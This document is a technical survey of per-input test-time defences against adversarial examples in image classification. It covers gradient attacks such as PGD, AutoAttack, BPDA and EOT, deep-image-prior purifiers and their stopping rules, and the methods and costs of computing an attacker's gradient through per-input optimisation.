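# Optimising a defence for each input: how test-time defences against adversarial examples work, what they cost and whether they resist gradient attacks

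## What a per-input defence is and how robustness is measured

A per-input defence protects a machine-learning classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. The defence runs partly at test time, solving a new optimisation problem for each image before it answers. It may fit a small neural network to the image, search for a cleaner version of it, or adjust the classifier. Most other defences are applied during training and produce a model that treats every input the same way. A per-input defence is also called an "adaptive test-time defence". Nearly all the research concerns image classification.

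### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Let f be a classifier that turns an image x into one score per class and answers with the class that scores highest. Let y be the correct class, and let L(f(x), y) be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less inclined to answer y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

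where x + δ must still be a valid image. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. In the ℓ∞ norm it caps the change to any single pixel value; in the ℓ2 norm it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change.

Researchers usually test robustness on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one in the picture by up to 8, about 3% of the range. People can barely see the difference. An ordinary classifier with no defence falls from 94.78% accuracy to 0% under these attacks, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models.

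Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. Ideally, researchers would measure it against the worst perturbation the budget allows, but they usually cannot compute that exactly for a large network, so they use the best attack they have. If that attack misses a perturbation that would fool the classifier, the image is wrongly counted as safe, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful one is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

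### Gradient attacks and the static yardstick

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both their tests and their training method on projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack begins at a random point inside the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. It then moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction. Where a value has strayed further than ε from the original, the attack pulls it back to the edge of the permitted range; this is the projection, written Π. Then it repeats:

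xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ].

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used PGD steps of 2 on the 255-point scale, with seven steps during training and twenty in their hardest test. Their defence, adversarial training, trains the network to classify the resulting images correctly by choosing the parameters that minimise the average of the maximised loss above. The trained network kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. RobustBench, which uses a stronger set of attacks, lists the paper's model at 44.04%.

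PGD can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. Their variant, APGD, adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with a large step of 2ε and checks progress at scheduled checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found.

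The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero when the classifier is nearly certain of the right answer, and computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. A defender can cause this by multiplying all the class scores by a large constant, which does not change the classifier's decisions. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio. This loss divides the gap between the score of the correct class and the best rival score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores does not change it.

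AutoAttack combines APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on a targeted form of the ratio loss, and two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB uses gradients to look for small perturbations that cross into another class. Square Attack searches at random using only the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

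RobustBench ranks models by this test, and its top models are the standard of comparison for any per-input defence. These models are static defences, meaning that their parameters and computation stay fixed after training. In April 2026 the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 73.71%, achieved by a large network adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.68%. The second-ranked model, MeanSparse, had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but it lost first place when an attack better suited to the extra operation inside the model reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

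This part of the leaderboard is a somewhat dated basis for comparison. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models on it, none published after 2024, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. Better static models may exist elsewhere. Bunzel also found that these models are on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. A per-input defence that could be added to an existing classifier without this loss would be attractive even if it were no more robust.

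### From a fixed classifier to one defence per input

A static classifier computes f(x). Some defences put a fixed filter g in front of it and compute f(g(x)), but an attacker who knows a differentiable filter can treat filter and classifier as one network and run PGD on the pair. Lin, Pfister and Zhang (2019), in *White-Box Adversarial Defense via Self-Supervised Data Estimation*, proposed to make the filter depend on the image. Their defence computes

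f(g(x; ω(x))),

where ω(x) is the result of an optimisation run on x itself. In their case ω(x) is the set of weights of a network that the defender trains on that one image. Two different images therefore pass through two different filters. Lin and colleagues call such a defender a functional, a rule that takes an input and returns a function.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, studied nine defences of this broad kind and divided them by what the optimisation changes. Seven of the nine use input purification, which changes the image. The defence searches for an estimate of the clean picture and passes it to a classifier whose parameters stay fixed. The objective of the search may be written by hand or learned by a network, and it may involve a generative model, a network trained to produce or restore realistic images.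 Model adaptation changes the classifier instead, so that the computation is closer to f(x; θ(x)), with parameters θ that depend on the input. It may change the weights, the activations inside the network, or the statistics with which the network rescales those activations. Croce and colleagues also include in this category networks whose layers are defined as the solution of an equation, which the computer must solve anew for each input.

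The same study identifies four building blocks, which designers combine freely. All nine defences use an iterative algorithm, and five of them use gradient descent, with between 1 and 40 steps. Seven use an auxiliary network, separate from the classifier, to score candidate images or alter them directly. Three use randomness, such as noise that the defence adds before it starts. One uses external data, comparing the input with a stock of other images. Each block makes the defence harder to attack by standard means and usually slower to run.

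One hope behind these designs is that a defence which examines the input before acting can treat clean and attacked images differently. Wu and colleagues, who published the Hedge Defense in 2021, argued that wrongly classified images have stronger loss gradients than correctly classified ones, so a suitable change to the input would alter the wrong predictions and leave most of the right ones intact. Test-time optimisation has also helped classifiers cope with natural image corruptions, which offers some encouragement, although these corruptions do not adapt to the defence as an attacker can.

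The second hope is to deny the attacker a gradient, since Lin and colleagues expected that it would be hard to work out how ω(x) changes with x. If the first hope came true, there would be fewer adversarial examples within the budget. The second could be fully realised and still leave all of them in place, only harder to find, and that protection would last until someone found another way to search.

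### Attacks on defences with no usable gradient

AutoAttack suits models that give the same answer each time for a given input and have meaningful gradients. RobustBench's rules therefore exclude models with zero gradients, randomised models and models that optimise during inference, a group that includes most per-input defences. Testing these defences requires other tools and a statement of what the attacker knows.

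In a white-box attack the attacker knows both the classifier and the defence, including the weights of any auxiliary network. If the defence uses random noise at test time, the attacker is usually assumed to know the distribution of the noise but not the values drawn. In a grey-box attack the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence in front of it. A black-box attacker knows neither, and can only send queries or work on a substitute model. Lin and colleagues claimed success in the white-box setting, which is the most demanding of the three.

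Many defences had seemed to pass white-box tests because their design made gradients useless to an attacker, although adversarial examples still existed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called such gradients obfuscated and distinguished three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation has no proper derivative; stochastic gradients vary with random draws; and vanishing or exploding gradients shrink or grow too much as they pass back through a very long computation. A per-input defence with noise, projections and dozens of iterations can have all three at once.

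Several results are signs that a defence relies on obfuscated gradients. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, or random sampling may find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Other signs are that attacks don't succeed more often with a larger perturbation budget, or that an unlimited budget doesn't reduce accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

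Their main tool against missing or useless derivatives was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards and substitutes something simpler when computing the gradient. A purifier is meant to return an image close to the one it received, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest substitute is the identity function:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f, taken at the point g(x).

The attacker purifies the current image, finds the change that would most raise the loss on the purified version, applies that change to the unpurified image, and repeats. Each step is only approximate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The attacker has to keep the real defence in the forward pass; when Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became far weaker or failed. Croce and colleagues warn that the identity can also be a poor approximation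 of a purifier that runs for many iterations.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking defences that use randomness. It comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which sought adversarial examples that would still fool a classifier after a change of angle or viewpoint. If a defence applies a random transformation, a single gradient reflects only one draw and may mislead the attacker. The attacker therefore samples many transformations at every step and averages the gradients. This is valid because the gradient of an expected value equals the expected value of the gradient. The averaging requires more computation. Croce and colleagues, for example, averaged 200 runs per step against one defence.

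Transfer attacks avoid the defence's gradient by computing a perturbation on one model and trying it on another. Against a static model, this tends to be weaker than using the model's own gradient. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 64.2% accuracy when seven-step PGD came from an independently trained copy, compared with 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradient. For a per-input defence, the natural model on which to compute the perturbation is the underlying classifier with the defence switched off. AutoAttack by default returns the original image whenever it fails, so transferring its output from a robust classifier mostly tests the defence on clean images. Croce and colleagues instead transferred the highest-loss perturbations, whether or not they had fooled the first model.

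Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced one such attack, the Boundary Attack, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. It takes a small random step, moves slightly towards the original picture, and keeps the result only if the model still gets it wrong. It repeats this, following the boundary between right and wrong answers, until the remaining perturbation is small. On CIFAR-10 its perturbations were about as small as those of the gradient attacks in the comparison. Masked gradients do not hinder it, but it has to query the model many times. RayS, a later attack of the same type, works within an ℓ∞ budget. Croce and colleagues allowed it 10,000 queries, which takes a lot of computation when the defence runs an optimisation for each query.

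The most effective attack differed across the nine defences in their study. Plain APGD worked best against one, RayS against another and a transfer attack from the undefended classifier against a third. The best attacks on the other six used BPDA, EOT or both. An adaptive attack is one tailored to a particular defence in this way.

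## Fitting a new network to each image

Some purifiers need no training in advance. For each image that arrives, the defender fits a new neural network, starting from random weights, to that image alone and sends the network's output to the classifier in place of the image. This requires no training data and no change to the classifier. It works only if the network reproduces the picture before the perturbation, and the defender stops fitting before it reproduces the perturbation too.

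### The deep image prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2018), in *Deep Image Prior*, asked what a convolutional network contributes to image restoration before any training. They wrote an image as f_θ(z), where z is a fixed array of random numbers and θ the network's weights, and fitted the weights to a single damaged image x₀:

minimise ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖² over θ.

*Deep Image Prior* fitted a new network to each of four images: a photograph, the same photograph with random noise added, a scrambled version of the photograph, and pure noise. The network fitted the photograph much faster than noise. This tendency to reproduce natural structure first is called the deep image prior (DIP).

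The effect is temporary, because these networks usually have far more weights than the image has pixels and can eventually reproduce almost anything. *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual course: the reconstruction gets closer to the clean image, peaks in quality, then gets worse as the network overfits to the noise. Researchers measure quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the reconstruction matches the clean image more closely. It equals 10 · log₁₀(M²/MSE) decibels, where M is the largest pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error.

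In a defence, x₀ is the received image x + δ, and the defender hopes that δ behaves like noise. Kattamis, Adel and Weller (2019) tried this early on in *Exploring Properties of the Deep Image Prior* and found that the network often ended up overfitting the adversarial image. In *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tracked the classifier's predictions while a network was fitted to an image that PGD had altered within 8/255. The main outlines appeared first, and the perturbation appeared later with the fine detail, when the picture looked very good to the eye. The fitting therefore has to stop before it reproduces the attacker's image, but if it stops too early, the classifier receives a blurred picture that it may misclassify even without an attack.

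An application to deepfake detectors shows both risks. Gandhi and Jain (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, perturbed faked portraits so that a detector classified them as real. One of their attacks was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. In one example they plotted, the detector classified the reconstruction of an FGSM-perturbed fake as "fake" until about iteration 5,000. After that, its output drifted to "real" as the perturbation reappeared in the reconstruction.

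Gandhi and Jain used the output of iteration 6,000 for every image, after trying values from 2,500 to 7,500. With a lowered decision threshold, the defended detector recognised 95% of the perturbed fakes that had previously fooled it. The attacks targeted the detector alone, and the test had only 100 images, ten of them real photographs. The researchers had trained the detector further on blurred images to prepare it for the softer reconstructions, but the defended detector still accepted only seven of the ten photographs as real at the ordinary threshold and nine at the lowered one.

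### RIDE

Lin and colleagues put their idea of the defender as a functional into practice in an algorithm called RIDE. It trains a network on the received image as a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover an image from a noisy copy. In RIDE the defender adds noise to the target as well as to the input. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network to turn the noisy input into the noisy target, using only the received image.
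2. Take the network's current estimate of the image, x_est(t).
3. Blend it with the running estimate: x(t) = αx(t−1) + (1−α)x_est(t).
4. Repeat, and classify the final estimate.

The default iteration counts are K = 2,000 and T = 5, and the noise level σ is 0.5. The blending weight α is 0.9, so each new estimate supplies a tenth of the updated image and one poor reconstruction has little influence on the result.

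The added noise makes it harder for the network to memorise individual pixel values, but it does not by itself separate the picture from the attack, because both noisy copies contain the same perturbation. If the noise averages to zero and the loss is the squared error, the best possible solution to the training problem is the received image, perturbation included. Like other defences of this type, RIDE depends on the network not reaching that solution. Lin and colleagues describe the algorithm as provably convergent, but convergence does not guarantee that the final image is free of the perturbation.

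The grey-box test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The undefended classifier scored 77.5% on clean images. With RIDE in place, accuracy was 51.7% under FGSM and 47.6% under PGD. Some of the fall from 77.5% may come from the reconstruction, so interpreting it also requires the defended classifier's accuracy on clean images. A related defence discussed below reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 17 points.

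Lin and colleagues made a much stronger claim about white-box attacks, reporting accuracy under BPDA of 98% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 76% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. Taken at face value, the 2019 CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 73.71% of the best static model on RobustBench in April 2026, but the two figures come from very different attacks.

The attacker in these tests ran PGD for ten iterations. That is few for BPDA, whose gradients are approximate, but RIDE needs 140 seconds per image, which made longer attacks slow. The comparison with other defences is also weak, because Lin and colleagues copied the other defences' results from a paper that used different perturbation budgets. A defence tested at a smaller budget will look better than one tested at a larger budget, even if the two are equally robust.

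For a convincing white-box test, researchers would also need to run the attack until more iterations no longer reduce accuracy, and use EOT against the random noise. They would need to check for the signs of obfuscated gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues, and try differentiating through the fit, which Lin and colleagues expected to be impractical. No independent re-evaluation of RIDE is known, so the available figures come from its designers.

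### Rules for stopping the fit

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of iterations. Zhu and colleagues used 400 on ImageNet, and Gandhi and Jain used 6,000 on faces. Differences in the images and settings could explain much of that gap. But Wang and colleagues found that the iteration at which quality peaked varied considerably across images and restoration tasks, so stopping at any fixed number will be too early for some inputs and too late for others.

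A crude rule is easier to tolerate if a single fitted network doesn't have to remove the whole perturbation. Zhu and colleagues first estimate how strongly an image has been perturbed, and send only heavily perturbed images through the DIP network to reduce the perturbation to a small one. JPEG compression and a mirror flip then deal with what remains. *Unsupervised Adversarial Defense through Tandem Deep Image Priors* (Shi, Fan and colleagues, 2020) uses one network to capture the main content of the image and a second to recover a clean version from the first one's output.

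In *DIPDefend* (2020), Dai, Feng and colleagues chose the stopping point separately for each image. Their rule uses the PSNR between the reconstruction and the received image, which the defender can always compute. They assume that this PSNR rises quickly while the network fits natural content and more slowly once it begins to fit the perturbation. The defence smooths the PSNR curve and stops at its peak. A later article by the same group, *Deep image prior based defense against adversarial examples* (2022), describes the network as first learning features that resist perturbation and then features that are sensitive to it. It claims that adaptive stopping gives every adversarial input its own defender, much as Lin and colleagues had proposed.

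Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, argued that this rule can miss the right moment when an attack pushes the image only just across a decision boundary, the border between two classes. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack does this by looking for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Near the boundary the reconstruction changes smoothly, and the PSNR curve gives little sign of where the classifier's answer changes. Wang and colleagues' work on restoration raises a more general doubt, because they looked for a relation between the fitting loss and the true quality of the reconstruction and found none. PSNR measured against the received image is the squared fitting error on a logarithmic scale, so their finding bears directly on DIPDefend.

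Ding and colleagues use the classifier to find the moment. They run the fit for 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 or 3,000 on ImageNet and classify 200 evenly spaced reconstructions from the run. If two neighbouring reconstructions x(t) and x(t+1) receive different labels, the path has crossed a decision boundary. The defence ignores crossings in the first 50 iterations and those where the reconstruction still differs too much from the received image.

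For each remaining crossing, the defence tries mixtures of the two reconstructions until it finds an image x_b at which the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal scores. It then moves that image away from the received one:

x_b + β(x_b − x₀), with β = 0.5.

If the last crossing led from the correct class into the attacker's, this step moves back towards the correct class. The defence averages the results for the last 15 crossings and classifies the average. Averaging also reduces the errors in individual reconstructions. If the defence finds no crossing, it averages the last 15 reconstructions instead, on the assumption that the fit never reached the adversarial region.

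The same step could do harm on a clean image. The path may cross from a wrong class into the right one as the picture becomes recognisable, and moving away from the received image would then lead back towards the wrong class. The two conditions that determine which crossings count should exclude many such cases, because they remove the early, blurred part of the path.

Ding and colleagues compared the two rules on 1,000 images from each dataset. The attacks in the table were computed against the classifier alone, which was a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-101 for ImageNet. FGSM and PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

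| Dataset and defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 92.9% | 44.4% | 0% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DIPDefend | 83.2% | 58.4% | 73.6% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues | 85.6% | 60.1% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet, none | 90.3% | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, DIPDefend | 73.0% | 32.7% | 49.1% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet, Ding and colleagues | 84.5% | 39.4% | 67.8% | 82.7% |

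The newer rule is better in every column, including on clean images, which suggests that choosing the moment badly lowers accuracy even without an attack. Zhu and colleagues tested DIPDefend on clean ImageNet images that their undefended ResNet-152 had all classified correctly, and 79% were still classified correctly with the defence. In both studies, the defence made the classifier misclassify roughly a fifth of the clean images it would otherwise get right.

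FGSM reduced the defended classifiers' accuracy more than PGD did, although PGD is a much stronger attack on the undefended classifier. Zhu and colleagues saw the same reversal with DIPDefend at 8/255, where accuracy was 26% under FGSM and 60% under PGD. This is probably because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, whereas PGD produces a finer pattern that is more specific to the classifier and easier for the reconstruction to disrupt. The strongest perturbation for the undefended classifier is evidently not the strongest for the defended one, so these figures are a poor guide to what an attacker who knew about the defence could achieve.

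### Attacks designed with the defence in mind

Ding and colleagues did test such attackers, on CIFAR-10. One ran PGD for 15 iterations, using BPDA with the identity as the substitute derivative. With a budget of 2/255, their method scored about 3 percentage points higher than DIPDefend, and both did far better than three purifiers that rely on pretrained networks. With 4/255 and 8/255, its lead over the other defences ranged from about 10 points (DIPDefend) to about 50 (a method based on super-resolution).

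The other attack, HopSkipJump, is decision-based and does not use the defence's gradient. Ding and colleagues gave it 200, 1,000 or 2,500 queries per image, and their method again did better than its rivals at each setting. This is evidence that the ranking does not come only from the identity approximation.

Both tests were fairly light. Croce and colleagues allowed their decision-based attack 10,000 queries, four times as many. Their warning about the identity substitute also applies strongly here, because the output comes from 1,000 optimisation steps followed by a further calculation with selected reconstructions. The network starts from random values, so the optimisation can take a different path when it is run again on the same image. An attacker could use EOT to account for this.

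An attacker who knows the stopping rule could also target it more directly, by finding a perturbation for which the classifier gives the same wrong answer at every sampled point after the warm-up. The defence then detects no crossing, proceeds as if the fit has not reached the adversarial region, and averages the last 15 reconstructions, which are closest to the attacker's image. It is an open question whether such perturbations exist within the usual budgets. Standard BPDA raises the loss on the final output and does not search for them specifically.

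The prior has a similar weakness. It delays the fitting of noise because noise has little natural structure, but an attacker can use a perturbation that doesn't resemble noise. Zhu and colleagues point out that a larger perturbation may extend into the low frequencies, the broad shapes and gradual changes of colour that a DIP network reproduces early. An attacker could also produce the adversarial image with a DIP network, adding the requirement that the classifier get the output wrong. The perturbation would then have structure that the defender's network fits readily, so there might be no good moment to stop fitting.

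### What is now known about early stopping

Most research on when to stop fitting concerns image restoration, where the noise comes from a camera or scanner rather than an attack. Wang and colleagues proposed tracking the variance of W successive reconstructions (100 by default), measured as their average squared distance from their mean. This variance is large while the network is learning the picture. It should fall when the output is close to the clean image, then rise again as noise enters, so the method stops when it detects the minimum. On 1,024 photographs with real camera noise, the chosen reconstruction was on average 0.92 decibels below the best one produced during fitting, and the gap was less than 2 decibels for over 95% of the images.

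Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, found that the variance often reaches its minimum too early, especially on images with a lot of fine structure. They treat stopping as a validation problem. Suppose the defender had a second noisy copy of the same picture, y₂ = x + η₂, with independent noise of mean zero and variance σ². For a reconstruction x̂ₜ fitted only to the first copy, and n pixels, the expected error against the second copy would be

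(1/n)‖x̂ₜ − x‖² + σ².

The last term does not change during the fit, so the iteration that best matches the second copy is also, on average, closest to the unknown clean image.

Normally only one copy of the image is available, so Huang and colleagues construct a substitute for the second. For colour images, they compare the reconstruction of one colour channel with the received version of whichever other channel is most similar. For greyscale images, they leave about 2% of the pixels out of the fit and check the reconstruction on those. Another method makes two noisy copies of the received image by adding random noise to it twice. It fits the first noisy copy alongside the original and uses the second noisy copy as a reference.

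These methods stop close to the best iteration. With strong Gaussian noise on Urban100, a set of highly structured photographs, the variance rule left an average gap of 2.75 decibels from the best result. The colour-channel rule reduced the gap to 0.18 decibels on the same reconstruction paths. In one run, the best iteration was 1,748, and two of the new rules stopped at 1,625 and 1,759. The pixel-holding method was less dependable with Poisson noise and did worse than the variance rule on two of four medical datasets. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Poisson noise varying in strength with image brightness.

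An adversarial perturbation depends on the image far more closely, and their own analysis indicates why this matters. They split the error in the received image into a part s that the reference shares and a part that it does not. Validation then steers the fit towards x + s instead of x. If S is the mean square of the shared part and σ² the variance of the rest, their simplified model puts the best match at the point where the network has absorbed a fraction

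S / (S + σ²)

of the error. When a defender makes two copies by adding noise to an attacked image, the whole perturbation is in both. If the received image contains no other error, σ² is zero and the fraction is one, so in this model validation would recommend fitting the perturbation completely. Comparing colour channels or held-out pixels might do better, but only to the extent that the attack differs between the parts being compared.

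An adversarial perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel is also much smaller than the noise Huang and colleagues used, which was Gaussian with a level of 0.26, or about eight times 8/255 if the full colour range is 1. Such a perturbation leaves the received image with a PSNR of at least 30 decibels against the clean one, higher than the average peak in any of their denoising tests. A DIP reconstruction can easily contain more error from blur than from the attack. PSNR may then peak late, after enough of the perturbation has returned to change the classifier's prediction, so a rule that finds the peak perfectly could still be wrong for a defence.

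## Computing the attacker's gradient through a per-input optimisation

An attacker who runs PGD against a per-input defence wants the gradient of the whole system, including the optimisation that the defender carries out for each image. If g(x; ω(x)) is the purified image, the chain rule gives its derivative as

dg/dx = ∂g/∂x + (∂g/∂ω) · (dω/dx).

Any deep-learning library can compute ∂g/∂x, the effect of changing the image while the fitted weights stay fixed. It is harder to compute dω/dx, which is how the fitted weights change with the image. Lin and colleagues based their case for RIDE on the claim that an attacker cannot estimate dω/dx.

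### The hidden-gradient argument

An attacker can study a static classifier's weights once and reuse them, but RIDE's weights do not exist until an image arrives. They come from a long training run, no formula expresses them in terms of x, and a small change to the image may change the course of training. Each step of PGD produces a new image with its own weights ω. Attackers usually get around such obstacles by using BPDA with the identity's derivative as the substitute, but this assumes that the purifier g behaves almost like the identity. Lin and colleagues accepted that g(x) ≈ x probably holds for RIDE, but denied that this implies that the derivative of g is close to that of the identity.

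They were right that closeness of values does not guarantee closeness of derivatives. Take a filter that turns each colour value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, into

g(x) = x + 0.005 · sin(1000x).

The output never differs from the input by more than 0.005, little more than one level on the 255-point scale. But the derivative, 1 + 5 · cos(1000x), ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative for about 44% of inputs, so an attacker who followed it would often move the wrong way.

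This does little to protect the filter, because an attack moves by finite steps. If a purifier never moves an image by more than a distance a, then for any perturbation δ

‖g(x + δ) − g(x) − δ‖ ≤ 2a.

In the example, 2*a* is 0.01 and a perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.031, so the output moves by between 0.021 and 0.041 in the direction the attacker intended, whatever the local derivative is. The identity is a better guide here than the exact gradient. Athalye and colleagues relied on the same effect to break JPEG compression and a filter that reduces the number of colour levels. Rounding gives such filters a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but the identity substitute still worked. The guarantee weakens as *a* grows, and it is useless once the purifier changes the picture more than the attacker does, which can easily happen when a DIP network blurs it.

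The larger flaw in the argument is ignoring that a white-box attacker has the algorithm that computes ω and can run it on any image, including every intermediate image of a PGD attack. If the algorithm is deterministic, the same image always produces the same weights, so the whole defence is a fixed function of x even though the weights differ between images. The lack of an explicit formula does not prevent differentiation either. Software libraries routinely differentiate the eigenvalues of large matrices, which have no general formula. As a last resort, an attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one colour value at a time and recording the change in the loss. This would be slow, because each gradient for a CIFAR-10 image would take 3,073 runs of the defence, one for the original image and one for each of its 3,072 colour values.

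Designers of other defences have made similar arguments. One of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues attacked adds corrections to a network's activations and optimises them for each image. Its designers argued that the gradients of this optimisation were too difficult to calculate, and that an adaptive attack would have to drive the corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues disagreed because an attacker can approximate the gradients, and the classifier can still be wrong when the corrections are not zero. The designers of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to purify images, also dismissed end-to-end attacks, citing the computation required and vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues mounted such an attack with BPDA. They also objected to counting an attacker's computing time as robustness. If two defences are otherwise equally robust, one does not become more robust because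 finding an adversarial example against it takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Unrolling the optimisation

Suppose the defender starts from fixed weights w₀ and takes K steps of gradient descent on an objective D(w, x), such as the error between a network's output and the received image:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ∇_w D(wₖ, x), with ω(x) = w_K.

Each step is an ordinary calculation, so the attacker can differentiate through all of them in turn, a method called unrolling. Let Jₖ be the derivative of wₖ with respect to the image. It starts at zero, because the starting weights do not depend on the image, and then follows the rule

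Jₖ₊₁ = (I − ηHₖ) Jₖ − ηBₖ,

where Hₖ is the matrix of second derivatives ∂²D/∂w² at step k and Bₖ is the mixed derivative ∂²D/∂w∂x. After the last step, J_K equals dω/dx exactly. The attacker never has to write this matrix out. For a network with two million weights and a CIFAR-10 image it would have about six billion entries, but backpropagation starts from the classifier's loss and carries a single vector back through the steps.

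Computing the gradient is simple when the optimisation is short. Against a defence that takes one purification step, Croce and colleagues changed the published code only to let gradients flow through that step. Another defence makes ten denoising updates with a trained network. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA, although every part of the calculation was differentiable. Attacking it with the direct gradient roughly halved the reported robust accuracy.

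Longer runs need more memory, because backpropagation uses intermediate results from every step. One example is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking the gradient through only five denoising steps needed up to 25 GB, while the model itself takes up 2 GB.

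Gradient checkpointing avoids most of this memory use by computing each step twice. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) runs the purifier forwards and saves only the image after each step and the random noise used in that step. It then works backwards through the saved images one at a time, recomputing the step that followed each image, differentiating that step and discarding the intermediate results. Differentiation therefore needs the same amount of memory however many steps the purifier takes. The number of saved images still grows, but each is small and can be stored in the computer's ordinary memory.

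If a defence fits a network to each input, the attacker has to save the network's weights at every step instead of an image, which takes more memory. With two million four-byte weights, 1,000 steps would fill 8 GB. Common optimisers keep two more numbers for each weight, which raises this to 24 GB. The attacker can instead save only every 32nd state and recompute the steps in between when they are needed. This keeps about 64 states in memory at once, or 1.5 GB, but adds roughly one run of the defence per gradient. Each step of the fit also computes a gradient, so unrolling it requires second derivatives, which takes more time. A determined attacker with a good graphics card can still do all this, at least for small images.

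Experiments on diffusion purifiers indicate that measured robustness depends on the quality of the attacker's gradient. DiffPure, the best known of these purifiers, was introduced with an attack based on the adjoint method. This method treats purification as a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards to obtain the gradient without storing the intermediate steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the method's dependence on the numerical solver, and *ADBM* (2024) notes that later researchers found the attack flawed. DiffPure's designers measured 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the adjoint method. Using full gradients, APGD and 20 EOT samples, Du and colleagues measured 45.69% on a purifier of the same kind.

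Other differences between the two tests may account for part of that gap. The advantage over better attacks is also less certain. *DiffAttack* (2023) saves memory by running the purifier forwards and backwards in segments, and adds a loss at intermediate steps to disrupt the denoising. Its published result was 46.88%, only about a point above Du and colleagues' figure. When Du and colleagues reran it with their own validation procedure, they obtained 55.49%, which they attributed to the loss it used.

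### When exact gradients do not help

A gradient can be exact and still be useless to an attacker. Applying the rule for Jₖ repeatedly gives

J_K = −η Σₖ [(I − ηH_{K−1}) ⋯ (I − ηHₖ₊₁)] Bₖ.

Each later step multiplies the effect of an early step by a factor. In a direction where η times the curvature is 0.01, each factor is 0.99, and after 1,000 steps the product is about 0.00004. If the curvature is negative and each factor is 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Gradients of this size describe how the output changes in a tiny neighbourhood of the image and may be a poor guide to how it changes under a perturbation of 8/255.

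How hard the optimisation is to unroll depends on where the received image enters it. A DIP network is fitted to that image, which therefore affects every step through Bₖ, and the contributions from the last few steps pass through very few factors. Vanishing gradients should therefore be less of an obstacle than the number of iterations suggests, although exploding gradients remain possible. A purifier that uses the received image only as its starting point is harder to unroll, because the whole gradient has to pass through every step.

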